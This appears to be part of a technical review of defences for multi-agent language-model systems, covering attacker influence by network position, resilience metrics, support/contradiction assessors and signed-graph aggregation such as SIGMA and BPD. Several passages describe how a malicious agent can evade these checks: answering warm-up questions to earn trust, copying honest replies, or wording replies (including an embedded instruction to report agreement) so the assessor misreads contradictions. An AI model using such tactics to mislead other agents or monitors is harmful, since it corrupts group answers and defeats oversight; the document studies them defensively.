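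The table shows the accuracy of Self-collaboration, a chain of analyst, coder and tester, on code generation.

| Remedy | No faulty agent (%) | AutoTransform (%) | AutoInject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Under AutoTransform, the two remedies together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost, or 96.4 per cent. Under AutoInject they recovered 93 per cent, and they did no harm when there was no fault. These results are strong, but they come from one system on a task where a careful reader can often find the error in the text. The Inspector was also honest. An agent that can rewrite every message has more power than any other agent in the group, and a bad one could insert errors everywhere.

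### An attacker at the centre

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, examined how much a central position helps an attacker. They borrowed the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists use to describe how people in a group revise their opinions. Each agent assigns a probability to every answer and repeatedly adjusts it towards its neighbours' views, while its initial belief pulls it back. Once the beliefs have settled, an honest agent's belief is

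$$b_i = (1-\psi)\,s_i + \psi \sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's initial belief, $w_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that goes to agent $j$, and $\psi$ is its susceptibility, a number between 0 and 1.

Consider an attacker that never changes its belief and sits at the centre of a star with $N$ agents. The other agents hear only the attacker, so its belief makes up a share $\psi$ of each of theirs. Averaged over the whole group, the attacker's share of the final opinion is

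$$\frac{1+(N-1)\psi}{N}$$

In a fully connected group, the attacker competes with the honest agents for attention. If each honest agent gives it a share $w$ of its attention, the attacker's share of the final opinion is

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{w(N-1)\psi}{N\,[1-\psi(1-w)]}$$

An attacker at the edge of a star has the least influence, because it can reach the other agents only through an honest agent at the centre. The table gives the shares for a susceptibility of 0.6 and equal attention to all neighbours. The last column shows the success rates that Abedini and colleagues measured in groups of six.

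| Attacker's position | Calculated share, 6 agents | Calculated share, 12 agents | Measured success rate, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Fully connected group | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Edge of a star | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The measured rate counts honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. It covers only questions that all of them ended up answering correctly when no attacker was present. This rate differs from the share of opinion, and the value 0.6 is only an illustration, so the close match in size means little. The order of the three positions is a better test, because the model predicts the same order for any susceptibility between 0 and 1. Abedini and colleagues averaged the results over six language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, using 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions on choosing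 a software tool. They prompted the attacker to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer for ten rounds.

The model also described the course of the debates well. When the researchers fitted it to the agents' stated probabilities, it accounted for 85 to 98 per cent of the variation, depending on the language model and the task. It accounted for 77 to 97 per cent when they fitted it only to the earlier rounds and used it to predict the last three.

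These results seem to contradict Huang and colleagues, who recommend hierarchies and found that a star held up better than a fully connected group. The findings differ mainly because the bad agent is in a different position. Huang and colleagues' argument for the star assumes a sound leader that limits the workers' errors. If an attacker is equally likely to occupy any of a star's six places, its expected success rate is (0.65 + 5 × 0.24)/6, or about 0.31, close to the 0.33 for the fully connected group. A star is therefore a reasonable choice if the operator can protect the centre, but a poor one if an attacker can choose its place.

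Increasing the group from four to eight agents generally made the attack less successful, but an attacker in the central position still had an advantage. Prompting honest agents to be more stubborn and persuasive also weakened the attack with most models, but stubborn agents are slower to accept corrections and may prevent the group from agreeing.

Abedini and colleagues also tried to reduce the attention the attacker receives. They tested every agent on ten warm-up questions and displayed a trust score based on the results beside each agent's messages. With GPT-5 mini, this cut the attack's success rate from 0.19 to 0.02. But an adaptive attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly earned a high score, and its success rate rose to 0.83. Updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions lowered this to 0.35, still higher than without trust scores.

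### Random failures and deliberate attacks

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, looked at a milder problem. In each round, every agent has the same probability $p$ of giving a random answer. If $F(p)$ is the group's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is

$$R = \frac{1}{F(0)}\int_0^1 F(p)\,dp$$

Zhou and colleagues estimate the integral from six error rates between 0 and 1. If a group's accuracy at these rates is 80, 78, 72, 60, 35 and 10 per cent, its resilience is 0.725, so it keeps 72.5 per cent of its original accuracy on average. Resilience is relative to the group's own starting accuracy, so a group can be resilient without being accurate. In one of their examples, ten agents choosing chess moves had a resilience of 0.812 but an accuracy of only 40.6 per cent.

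In tests on 30 random communication graphs, resilience generally rose with the number of agents and the number of links. Zhou and colleagues then trained a language model to design graphs with fixed numbers of agents and links. They also rewrote each agent's prompt using cases where its neighbours had corrected or misled it. The resulting systems had the highest resilience in every setting they tested. On difficult mathematics problems, these systems' resilience rose from about 0.81 with ten agents to 0.85 with twenty, while tripling the links among ten agents made almost no difference. Removing either the graph design or the prompt rewriting lowered resilience.

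For ten agents with ten links, the trained model produced a connected graph in which every agent had the same number of links. A competing method concentrated links on one agent and left others isolated. Spreading links evenly works well against random failures, since no single failure can then mislead most of the group. Zhou and colleagues did not test the design against a deliberate attack.

Random answers do less damage to a vote than consistently wrong ones, because a guessing agent sometimes votes for the right answer. In the two-option example, the majority is right 72.1 per cent of the time if two of the five agents guess, compared with 34.3 per cent if those two are always wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, an agent that fails in one round may recover in the next after reading its neighbours' replies, so an extra link can bring it a correction. A fixed attacker never recovers,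 and an extra link gives it another agent to mislead. Misspelt questions affect every agent at once, leaving no unaffected majority to correct the others.

The benefit of a larger group also depends on who joins it. Abedini and colleagues kept one attacker while adding honest agents, so the attacker's share of the group shrank. If an operator recruits new agents from the same source as the bad ones, their share may stay the same. With a share $f$ of always-wrong agents and honest agents that are right with probability $p$, the expected share of correct votes is $(1-f)p$. A larger group helps in the long run only if this is above one half, or

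$$f < 1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

If honest agents are right 70 per cent of the time, enlarging the group makes a majority vote more accurate only when fewer than 28.6 per cent of all agents are always wrong. When a fifth are always wrong, going from 5 agents to 25 raises the vote's accuracy from 65.2 to 77.2 per cent. When two-fifths are always wrong, the same increase lowers it from 34.3 to 12.7 per cent.

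## How support and contradiction are read from the agents' messages

Agents exchange text that carries no positive or negative sign, so every signed method starts with a relation assessor, a function or model that decides whether two replies support or contradict each other. Existing systems compare text embeddings, compare final answers, or ask a language model to read both replies.

### Similarity of text embeddings

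An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained encoder computes from a text, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

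SIGMA, the signed-graph system of He and colleagues, used this measure in its first version of May 2026. It took the sign and the strength of an edge from a single pairwise function, $f_{ij}$:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{sign}(f_{ij})\,|f_{ij}|$$

The right-hand side is $f_{ij}$ again, which He et al. compute as the cosine similarity of embeddings from MiniLM, a small encoder that turns each text into 384 numbers. The main text gives no threshold. Taken literally, the rule produces a negative edge only if two embeddings are more than 90 degrees apart.

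Two replies to one question are unlikely to be that far apart, because they share its subject and much of its vocabulary. A crude embedding that counts how often each word occurs shows the problem. Suppose reply 1 to the shop question is "The rise applies to the reduced price, so the two changes do not cancel and the answer is C." Reply 2 is "The rise applies to the reduced price, so the two changes do cancel and the answer is B." The two replies give opposite answers, but their cosine is

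$$\frac{29}{\sqrt{31\times 30}} \approx 0.95$$

Reply 3 supports reply 1 in different words: "Multiplying 0.8 by 1.2 gives 0.96, a loss of 4 per cent, hence C." The only word it shares with reply 1 is "C", and their cosine similarity is 0.05. Any threshold between 0.05 and 0.95 would label the contradiction as support and the support as contradiction.

Unlike word counts, a modern encoder can produce a negative cosine. It would also recognise that replies 1 and 3 concern the same subject, but it may still miss a negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.96 between two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in the words "very well". The cosine rose to 0.98 when one of the sentences was negated.

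*Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) found the same pattern in a small set of biomedical sentences. Pairs that differed by a negation or an antonym had a higher average cosine similarity than pairs that experts had rated as highly similar. This held for every model tested, although the sample was too small for a useful significance test. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) suggests that one cause is the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

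Training can reduce the problem. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes an encoder fine-tuned on negated sentences. The encoder's similarity scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the ratings in the accompanying test set, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with an encoder trained to separate honest texts from hostile ones. The encoder reached an AUROC of 0.9946 when the hostile texts argued for a different verdict. AUROC is the chance that the encoder rates a randomly chosen hostile text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

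Even with this encoder, a contradiction may not produce a negative cosine. A system could subtract a threshold from every similarity, but the right threshold depends on how much the replies normally vary. When Xu and colleagues had ten agents check claims about the climate, the honest replies lay at a median angle of 0.528 radians (cosine 0.86) from their common centre, and a tenth of them lay beyond 0.992 radians (cosine 0.55). A threshold of 0.8 on similarity to the centre would have rejected many honest replies.

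SIGMA's first version did produce negative edges. In one of its worked arithmetic problems, an agent received a final weight of −0.20, meaning that its negative edges outweighed its positive ones. Plain MiniLM similarity would be unlikely to give this result for replies to the same problem, so the implementation may have included a step that the description omits. He and colleagues argue that signed aggregation improves the signal-to-noise ratio, but their theory does not explain how the signs are obtained, because it assumes that they already match the true relations.

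### Matching final answers

A simpler assessor extracts the final answer from each reply and returns plus one if the answers match and minus one if they differ. It gets replies 1 and 2 right because B and C are different answers. It works best on multiple-choice and numerical answers, which a program can extract and compare exactly. It needs extra rules to recognise that "0.96 of the original" and "4 per cent lower" mean the same thing, and it has little to compare when the task is to write a plan or a summary.

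Its main weakness is that it ignores the reasoning, and replies can agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. Suppose reply 4 is "Two percentage changes always lose the product of the percentages, here 4 per cent, hence C." Replies 3 and 4 then agree on C, but the rule in reply 4 is false in general, although it works for a cut followed by a rise. For two successive rises of 20 per cent, it would predict a total rise of 40 − 4 = 36 per cent, while the multiplication in reply 3 gives 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, a rise of 44 per cent.

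| Replies | Word-count cosine | Final answers | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | Different | Contradictory |
| 1 and 3 | 0.05 | The same | Compatible |
| 3 and 4 | 0.38 | The same | Incompatible |

Reply 4 does no harm on this question if the user wants only the letter. But a signed method could count it as independent confirmation of the calculation, or another agent could adopt the false rule and apply it elsewhere.

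An attacker can exploit the same gap. In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues generated 40 attacks on ten climate claims. Each attack gave the same verdict as the honest majority or largest group and cited real evidence, but either stretched the conclusion beyond that evidence or replaced the reasoning with an argument that the evidence did not support. All 40 passed a filter that grouped replies by verdict, and 35 still passed after a filter on embeddings was added.

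A later, larger test used 200 attacks and 400 honest replies. The encoder's AUROC fell to between 0.621 and 0.744, depending on the attack and on whether the attacker imitated the honest agents' style. With the threshold set to reject 5 per cent of honest replies, the encoder caught between 0 and 8 per cent of the attacks. Although it separated opposing verdicts almost perfectly, it was nearly useless for detecting bad reasoning behind the right verdict.

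A vocabulary check did better, catching between 38 and 80 per cent of the attacks at the same false-alarm rate. It compares each reply with the words that appear in more than half of the other replies. However, unusual wording does not necessarily indicate contradiction, because an honest agent with an original argument may also use unusual words.

In a pilot with only eight tasks, Xu and colleagues found that a stricter output format made the embeddings of honest replies about twenty times less spread out, while the attacks remained as far away as before. This suggests that embeddings are more useful for short, structured replies than for free text.

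### A language model as the assessor

A language model can read the question and both replies, and decide whether their claims are compatible. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling*, which presents the later version of SIGMA, describes an assessor of this kind. For each pair of replies, it returns a label (support, contradiction or uncertain), a confidence $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reason based on the text. Matching answers alone are not enough for support, and a contradiction label requires a specific claim that conflicts with the other reply. The edge is then

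$$A_{ij} = \begin{cases} +\gamma_{ij} & \text{for support}\\ -\gamma_{ij} & \text{for contradiction}\\ 0 & \text{for uncertain}\end{cases}$$

The system relabels support or contradiction as uncertain if the model's confidence is below 0.5 or the model gives no reason. It also treats a malformed response as uncertain. A contradiction between replies 1 and 2 would give an edge of −0.9 at confidence 0.9, but no signed edge at confidence 0.4. The uncertain label means that the model compared the replies without reaching a conclusion, and the system records these pairs for the final adjudicator.

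The threshold is useful only to the extent that the model's confidence reflects how often its judgements are right. As with agents' confidence in their own answers, a model may report 0.9 for judgements that are right much less than 90% of the time. Nearly all its mistakes would then pass the threshold and become strong edges. He and colleagues measured how removing contradiction labels or rechecking changed the final accuracy, but these tests do not show how often the labels were right.

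Rechecking gives the assessor a second chance. By default, SIGMA reassesses one pair per question and keeps a label of support or contradiction only if both assessments agree on it. Otherwise, the pair becomes uncertain. To choose the pair, it computes

$$\pi_{ij} = u_{ij} + t_{ij} + b_{ij} + 2d_{ij}$$

The term $u$ is 1 for an uncertain pair and $1-\gamma$ for any other pair. The term $t$ is 1 if the pair belongs to an unbalanced triad, $b$ is 1 if the pair's label affects a provisional grouping of the replies, and $d$ is 1 if the two answers differ. Each of these three terms is 0 otherwise.

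With the default of three replies, this formula never selects a pair with matching answers when another pair has different answers. The three pairs form a single triad, so $t$ is the same for all of them. A pair with matching answers scores at most $1.5 + t$ if it is labelled support or contradiction, and 1 if it is labelled uncertain, because an uncertain label does not affect the grouping. A pair with different answers scores at least $2 + t$. If the assessor wrongly labelled replies 3 and 4 as support, the recheck would not correct the error.

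The other safeguards do not catch that error either. After the recheck, SIGMA changes support to uncertain if the two answers differ, which protects against a false positive edge between replies 1 and 2. When all the answers match, it returns the first reply without assessing any pair, so it does not detect when three agents reach the same answer by incompatible reasoning.

The later version is also unclear about which assessor produced the reported results. Its methods section describes the language model above, but its experimental section describes an assessor that combines MiniLM cosine similarity, answer consistency and confidence. It does not explain how the assessor combines them or where the boundary lies between support and contradiction. Readers therefore cannot treat SIGMA's benchmark scores as a test of the language-model assessor.

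Backward Propagation Detection (BPD), described by Wu, Zhang and colleagues in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2026), uses signs to trace which agents influenced the final answer. A language model outside the group compares each message with what its receiver wrote next. It returns −1 if the receiver contradicts the message, 0 if the receiver is neutral and 1 if the receiver agrees. The model gives no confidence score, so every edge counts equally. A 0 also differs in meaning from SIGMA's uncertain label, because the model has no separate way to report that it cannot tell.

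A score of 1 is supposed to mean that the message contributed to the receiver's reply, but the scoring prompt tests only for agreement between the two parties. An agent that had already chosen C before reading an argument for C will therefore produce the same score as an agent persuaded by that argument. Experiments by Hao and colleagues showed that many changes towards a peer's answer would have happened without the peer.

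Wu and colleagues checked the scorer by asking people to label 50 randomly chosen samples from the experiments. GPT-4o matched the human labels on 49 of them (98 per cent) and DeepSeek-V3 on 48 (96 per cent). This is good evidence that current models can recognise ordinary agreement and disagreement, though with so few samples GPT-4o's true rate could plausibly be as low as 89 per cent. No similar check exists for SIGMA's assessor.

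Small error rates also add up over a debate. In BPD's flat group of five agents, each agent comments on the other four agents' first answers, so there are 20 comments to compare with the revised answers. If each score is right 98 per cent of the time and errors are independent, at least one of the 20 is wrong in

$$1 - 0.98^{20} = 0.33$$

or a third of debates. At 89 per cent, the figure is 90 per cent of debates. Wu and colleagues do not report how many of the 50 samples were agreements, contradictions or neutral, or how many came from attackers. If most were plain agreements, the check would reveal little about the contradictions that a defence most needs to find.

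### What an attacker gains by misleading the assessor

In the earlier example, agents 1 and 2 chose C and supported each other with an edge of +0.9, while their edges to agent 5, which chose B, were −0.8 and −0.7. One simple way to use the signs is to add up each agent's edges, which gives agents 1 and 2 totals of 0.1 and 0.2, and agent 5 a total of −1.5. If agent 5 writes its reply so that the assessor labels both contradictions as support, the totals become 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5. Agent 5 then has almost as much weight as the other two without having persuaded anyone of B.

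Checking the triad's balance does not reveal this error. The signs were plus, minus and minus, and are now three pluses, so their product is positive in both cases. The same holds in a larger group, because every triad that contains the attacker includes exactly two of the attacker's edges, so reversing all of those edges leaves every product unchanged. If the assessor misreads only one of the two edges, the triad becomes unbalanced and a recheck may follow. An attacker therefore does best with a reply that misleads the assessor in the same way in every comparison, and this may well work because the same text appears in all of them.

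SIGMA's rule about different answers limits the attacker's gain, because it would change both false support labels to uncertain. Agent 5 would then have a total of 0 and the other two agents 0.9 each, so the attacker would avoid a negative weight but not receive a positive one.

An attacker can easily fool a detector that relies on embeddings by copying an honest reply and changing the word that matters. Wu and colleagues tested such an attack against BPD and against G-Safeguard, a trained detector that uses sentence embeddings. G-Safeguard identified the attacker in 83 per cent of cases in a flat group and 81 per cent in a hierarchy, compared with 95 and 94 per cent for BPD. This result fits the known weakness of embeddings, although the two defences also differ in other ways.

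A language model is harder to mislead by copying, but an attacker might still mislead it through the text it reads. The attacker's reply might praise the other agent's calculation before giving a different answer, or include an instruction to report agreement. BPD's prompt may make the model more vulnerable to the praise, because it tells the model to act as a sentiment analyser, and a reply can be friendly in tone while contradicting the other agent.

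Wu and colleagues tested what would happen if such an attack succeeded by letting a compromised agent reverse scores directly, turning −1 into 1 and 1 into −1. BPD's answer accuracy fell from 86 to 84 per cent in the flat group and from 87 to 85 per cent in the hierarchy. Without any defence, the original attack had reduced accuracy to 76 and 79 per cent respectively. They attribute the small loss to BPD's comparison of each agent's overall score with the others' scores, because a few reversed signs do not change those scores enough to hide the attacker.

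## How signs travel between agents and set the final weights

Once a relation assessor has given each pair of replies a sign, a signed method can use the signs in two ways. Signed message passing carries them from agent to agent, so that the relation between agents 2 and 3 affects how agent 1 treats agent 3. A signed readout adds up each agent's edges to set its weight in the final answer. The rules for passing signs along come from balance theory, which psychologists and mathematicians developed to describe likes and dislikes between people. Its original form divides a group into two camps, which fits poorly when a question has more than two possible answers.

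### Balance theory

In the 1940s, the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed that people try to keep their attitudes consistent. If Anna likes both Ben and Carl but Ben dislikes Carl, Anna will feel some tension, which she can relieve by changing her mind about either man. Cartwright and Harary (1956), in *Structural Balance*, generalised the theory to signed graphs, where a triad is balanced if its three signs multiply to plus one.

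If every pair in a group has an edge and every triad is balanced, the group splits into two camps, with support inside each camp and contradiction between them. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) gives a short proof. One camp consists of any chosen agent and its supporters, and the other consists of the agents that contradict it. Because every triad is balanced, any two supporters must support each other, as must any two opponents, and every supporter must contradict every opponent. One camp may be empty, in which case all the agents support each other.

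If some pairs of agents have no edge between them, checking the triads is not enough. Four agents in a ring with three supporting edges and one contradiction form no triads, yet no division into two camps fits their signs. In general, such a division exists exactly when every cycle, or closed loop of edges, has an even number of negative edges.

Suppose three agents answer the shop question with A, B and C. Each contradicts the other two, so all three edges are negative and the product of their signs is minus one. Three agents can give different answers to one question without any inconsistency, but balance theory treats this as a tension that two of them could resolve by allying against the third. That may be true of people with a common enemy. In 1967, the sociologist James Davis proposed a weaker condition that allows any number of camps and rules out only cycles with exactly one negative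 edge.

| Signs in the triad | Balanced (two camps) | Weakly balanced (any number of camps) | Meaning if signs compare answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | Yes | Yes | All three answers match |
| + − − | Yes | Yes | Two match and one differs |
| + + − | No | No | At least one sign is wrong |
| − − − | No | Yes | All three answers differ |

Davis's version therefore fits multiple-choice questions, while the two-camp version fits questions with two options.

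### Opinions on a signed graph

Balance theory describes which patterns of signs are consistent, but not how opinions change. The control theorist Claudio Altafini added a rule for this. Each agent $i$ has an opinion $x_i$, which is positive if it favours one answer, negative if it favours the other, and further from zero the stronger its view. If $a_{ij}$ is the signed edge from agent $j$ to agent $i$, the opinion changes at the rate

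$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j |a_{ij}|\,\bigl(\operatorname{sgn}(a_{ij})\,x_j - x_i\bigr)$$

An agent moves towards the opinions of its supporters and towards the opposite of its opponents' opinions. If every agent can influence every other, directly or through a chain, the outcome depends on whether the graph is balanced. In a balanced graph, the two camps settle on opposite opinions of equal strength. In an unbalanced graph, every opinion fades to zero, so no agent favours either answer.

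Suppose agents 1 and 2 support each other and both contradict agent 3, with edges of strength 1 in both directions. If their opinions start at 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6, they end at 0.6, 0.6 and −0.6. If agent 3 instead starts at +0.6, they end at 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2. The negative edges push agent 3 to the opposite side even though it started on the same side as the others. An assessor that wrongly labels a relation as contradiction could therefore create a disagreement. If all three edges are negative, the graph is unbalanced and all three opinions converge to zero, whatever their starting values.

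The condition that every agent can influence every other is essential. Suppose agents 1 and 2 contradict each other and agent 3 reads both, but neither reads agent 3. If agent 3 gives agent 1 three times as much weight as agent 2, agent 3's opinion settles at half the value of agent 1's. An agent that only reads others therefore ends up between the camps, at a point that depends on its weights.

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* cites experiments that did not support the idea that people shift their opinions away from those they dislike or differ from. It still recommends studying models of this behaviour, partly for their mathematics. Altafini's equation cannot show whether language models move away from replies labelled as contradictory.

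### Signed graph networks

Earlier machine-learning methods had already used balance theory, and *Signed Graph Convolutional Network* (Derr, Ma and Tang, 2018) built it into a graph convolutional network. This kind of network represents each node by a vector (a list of numbers) and updates it using the vectors of the node's neighbours, so after two layers information has travelled two steps. Averaging over all neighbours makes sense if linked nodes tend to be similar, but a negative link may mean that the nodes are dissimilar.

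Derr and colleagues therefore give each node two vectors, one for its "friends" and one for its "enemies". They classify an indirect relation by counting the negative links along the path. An even number suggests a friend, so a friend's friend and an enemy's enemy both count as friends. An odd number suggests an enemy. With $f_i$ as the friend vector and $e_i$ as the enemy vector, the update after the first layer is

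$$f_i^{(\ell)} = \sigma\!\left(W_f^{(\ell)}\left[\,\underset{j\in N_i^+}{\text{mean}}\, f_j^{(\ell-1)},\;\; \underset{k\in N_i^-}{\text{mean}}\, e_k^{(\ell-1)},\;\; f_i^{(\ell-1)}\right]\right)$$

Here $N_i^+$ and $N_i^-$ are the node's direct positive and negative neighbours, $W_f^{(\ell)}$ is a matrix of trained weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. The friend vector takes in the friend vectors of positive neighbours and the enemy vectors of negative ones. The enemy vector takes in the enemy vectors of positive neighbours and the friend vectors of negative ones.

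Derr and colleagues tested the network on four websites where users mark others as trusted or distrusted, or as friends or foes. They trained it on 80 per cent of the links and used it to predict the signs of the rest. The table shows the AUROC for telling positive links from negative ones. The middle column is for a two-layer version that keeps positive and negative links separate throughout, so it never treats an enemy's enemy as a friend.

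| Website | One layer | Two layers, signs kept apart | Two layers with the balance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-Alpha | 0.780 | 0.785 | 0.796 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| Slashdot | 0.784 | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| Epinions | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.864 |

The balance rule made a large difference on Epinions, a site for product reviews, but added at most 0.011 on the other three, so its value seems to depend on the community. Training can adapt the network to this by reducing the influence of an enemy's enemy where that relation predicts little. But even the smallest of the four websites had about 14,000 links to learn from, while five language-model agents have only ten pairs, and the pattern of signs may change with every question.

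### SIGMA's first version

*Conflict-Resilient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of SIGMA, which applies the balance rule to language-model agents without training any weights. This version selects agents for the question, assigns a sign to each pair, passes messages and combines the replies.

To select the agents, SIGMA scores each candidate by

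$$\lambda\, r_i + \frac{1-\lambda}{2}\,(d_i + c_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the candidate's relevance to the question, $d_i$ is its average dissimilarity to the other candidates and $c_i$ is its confidence. The confidence can come from checks of self-consistency, estimates of uncertainty or past performance. By default $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the system keeps the four or five agents with the highest scores.

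He and colleagues include dissimilarity to discourage repetition among the group's agents, but it can also favour an attacker. For example, two candidates might both have a relevance of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9. One shares the common view, has a dissimilarity of 0.1 and scores 0.65. The other argues for an unusual wrong answer, has a dissimilarity of 0.4 and scores 0.725, so it is more likely to join the group.

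After the assessor has signed the pairs, each agent has a supportive set $S_i$ and a conflicting set $K_i$. In the first layer, these contain its direct positive and negative neighbours:

$$S_i^{(1)} = N_i^+, \qquad K_i^{(1)} = N_i^-$$

Each further layer extends the sets by one step, using the rule that Derr and colleagues defined:

$$S_i^{(\ell+1)} = \bigcup_{k\in S_i^{(\ell)}} N_k^+ \;\cup \bigcup_{k\in K_i^{(\ell)}} N_k^-, \qquad K_i^{(\ell+1)} = \bigcup_{k\in K_i^{(\ell)}} N_k^+ \;\cup \bigcup_{k\in S_i^{(\ell)}} N_k^-$$

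In the shop example, agents 1, 2 and 3 first choose C, and agents 4 and 5 choose B. If signs are positive between agents that chose the same answer and negative between agents that chose different ones, agent 1 has the supportive set {2, 3} and the conflicting set {4, 5} in the first layer. In the second layer, the only change is that agent 1 joins its own supportive set, making it {1, 2, 3}.

This happens whenever a group has two camps and every pair has an edge, because a path with an even number of contradictions always ends in the camp where it started. If some pairs had no edge, the second layer could add information by inferring relations that the assessor had not judged. But SIGMA's first version assesses every pair, and its formula leaves out an edge only if the similarity is exactly zero.

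Each agent also has two states, a positive one $p_i$ for supportive information and a negative one $q_i$ for conflicting information. In each layer it updates them by

$$p_i^{(\ell)} = \mathcal{C}\Bigl(p_i^{(\ell-1)},\; \text{AGG}\bigl(\{p_j^{(\ell-1)}: j\in S_i^{(\ell)}\},\, \{q_j^{(\ell-1)}: j\in K_i^{(\ell)}\}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

$$q_i^{(\ell)} = \mathcal{C}\Bigl(q_i^{(\ell-1)},\; \text{AGG}\bigl(\{q_j^{(\ell-1)}: j\in S_i^{(\ell)}\},\, \{p_j^{(\ell-1)}: j\in K_i^{(\ell)}\}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

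Here AGG gathers the other agents' states, for instance by averaging them, and $\mathcal{C}$ combines the result with the agent's own state. This update uses the extended sets, whereas Derr and colleagues' network uses only direct neighbours in each layer. The states in the extended sets already contain messages from the previous layer, so two layers can carry information up to three steps.

In practice, SIGMA does all this by prompting instead of vector arithmetic. He and colleagues explain that agents receive one another's replies as text in structured prompts, not as embeddings. A prompt can label some replies as supportive and others as contradictory, but a language model cannot subtract one paragraph from another. The equations therefore show at most which replies an agent should treat as support and which as criticism. How closely an agent follows that guidance depends on the model,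 and it may still adopt a plausible wrong argument that the prompt labels as contradictory.

### Three answers that contradict one another

The recursion goes wrong as soon as there are three camps. Let agents A, B and C each give a different answer, so that every pair contradicts. In the first layer, agent A has no supporters and two opponents:

$$S_A^{(1)} = \varnothing, \qquad K_A^{(1)} = \{B, C\}$$

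Agent B's opponents are A and C, and agent C's are A and B. As an enemy's enemy counts as a friend, the second layer gives

$$S_A^{(2)} = \{A, B, C\}, \qquad K_A^{(2)} = \varnothing$$

SIGMA uses two layers by default. After the second layer, agent A's supportive set includes B and C, though both contradict it, and its conflicting set is empty. The same is true of the other two agents. A third layer swaps the sets, so A's supportive set is empty and its conflicting set contains all three agents, including A itself. The number of layers therefore determines whether B counts as a supporter or an opponent of A, even though neither agent has changed its answer.

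A triad with one negative edge has a similar problem. Suppose agent 1 supports agent 2, agent 2 supports agent 3, and agents 1 and 3 contradict each other. In the second layer, agent 1's supportive set gains agent 3 through agent 2, and its conflicting set gains agent 2 through agent 3. The sign of the indirect route between two agents in a triad is the product of the signs of the other two edges, which matches the sign of the direct edge exactly when the triad is balanced.

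With more agents, the two sets can also overlap. Suppose agents 1 and 2 give the same answer, while agents 3 and 4 give answers that differ from it and from each other. The second layer places agents 3 and 4 in both of agent 1's sets, because each is an enemy of agent 1's friend (agent 2) and of one of agent 1's enemies (the other of the pair). The update then uses each of them on both sides of the calculation. A recursion based on Davis's condition would avoid these errors by drawing no conclusion from two negative edges in a row. It would still treat a friend's friend as a friend and a friend's enemy as an enemy.

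### What the readout adds up

After the message passing, SIGMA gives agent $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\sum_j A_{ij}}{\sum_p \left|\sum_q A_{pq}\right|}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the signed edge between agents $i$ and $j$. The top line is the agent's support minus its contradiction. The bottom line is the same for all agents and scales the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1. The formula then multiplies each agent's final state by its weight and adds the results.

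This step also takes place in text. A language model receives the replies with their weights and writes the answer, or a simple program processes them. One of He and colleagues' examples shows that the answer cannot be a literal weighted sum. On a question about someone's follower growth, four agents had weights of 0.35, −0.20, 0.35 and 0.10, and the system correctly answered 180. Even if all four agents had answered 180, the weighted sum would have been 0.60 × 180 = 108.

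In another example, on a programming task, the five weights were 0.45, −0.15, 0.30, 0.10 and −0.10. Their absolute values add up to 1.10, which the formula does not allow. Heavy rounding could explain this, or the program may calculate the weights differently.

He and colleagues do not analyse how the formula treats colluding agents, but the calculation is short. Suppose $h$ honest agents all give the right answer and $m$ colluding agents all give the same wrong one. Let every matching pair have an edge of +1 and every differing pair an edge of −1. An honest agent then has a total of $(h-1)-m$, and a colluding agent has $(m-1)-h$. Adding up each side and subtracting gives

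$$h(h-1-m) - m(m-1-h) = (h-m)(h+m-1)$$

The second factor is positive in any group of two or more, so the larger camp always has the higher total. When signs depend only on whether answers match, the readout on two camps is a majority vote.

When three agents choose the right answer, C, and two choose B, the right side's combined total leads by 1 × 4 = 4. Each agent that chose C has two supporters and two contradictions, so its total is zero. Each agent that chose B has one supporter and three contradictions, so its total is −2. After scaling, the weights are 0, 0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. C leads because B's weights are negative, but no reply has a positive weight for the final model to rely on. If the three agents are the attackers, the right answer gets the negative weights.

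Strengths can change this result. Let each edge between honest agents have strength $p$, each edge between colluding agents strength $q$, and each edge across the divide strength $-r$. The difference between the sides becomes

$$h(h-1)\,p - m(m-1)\,q$$

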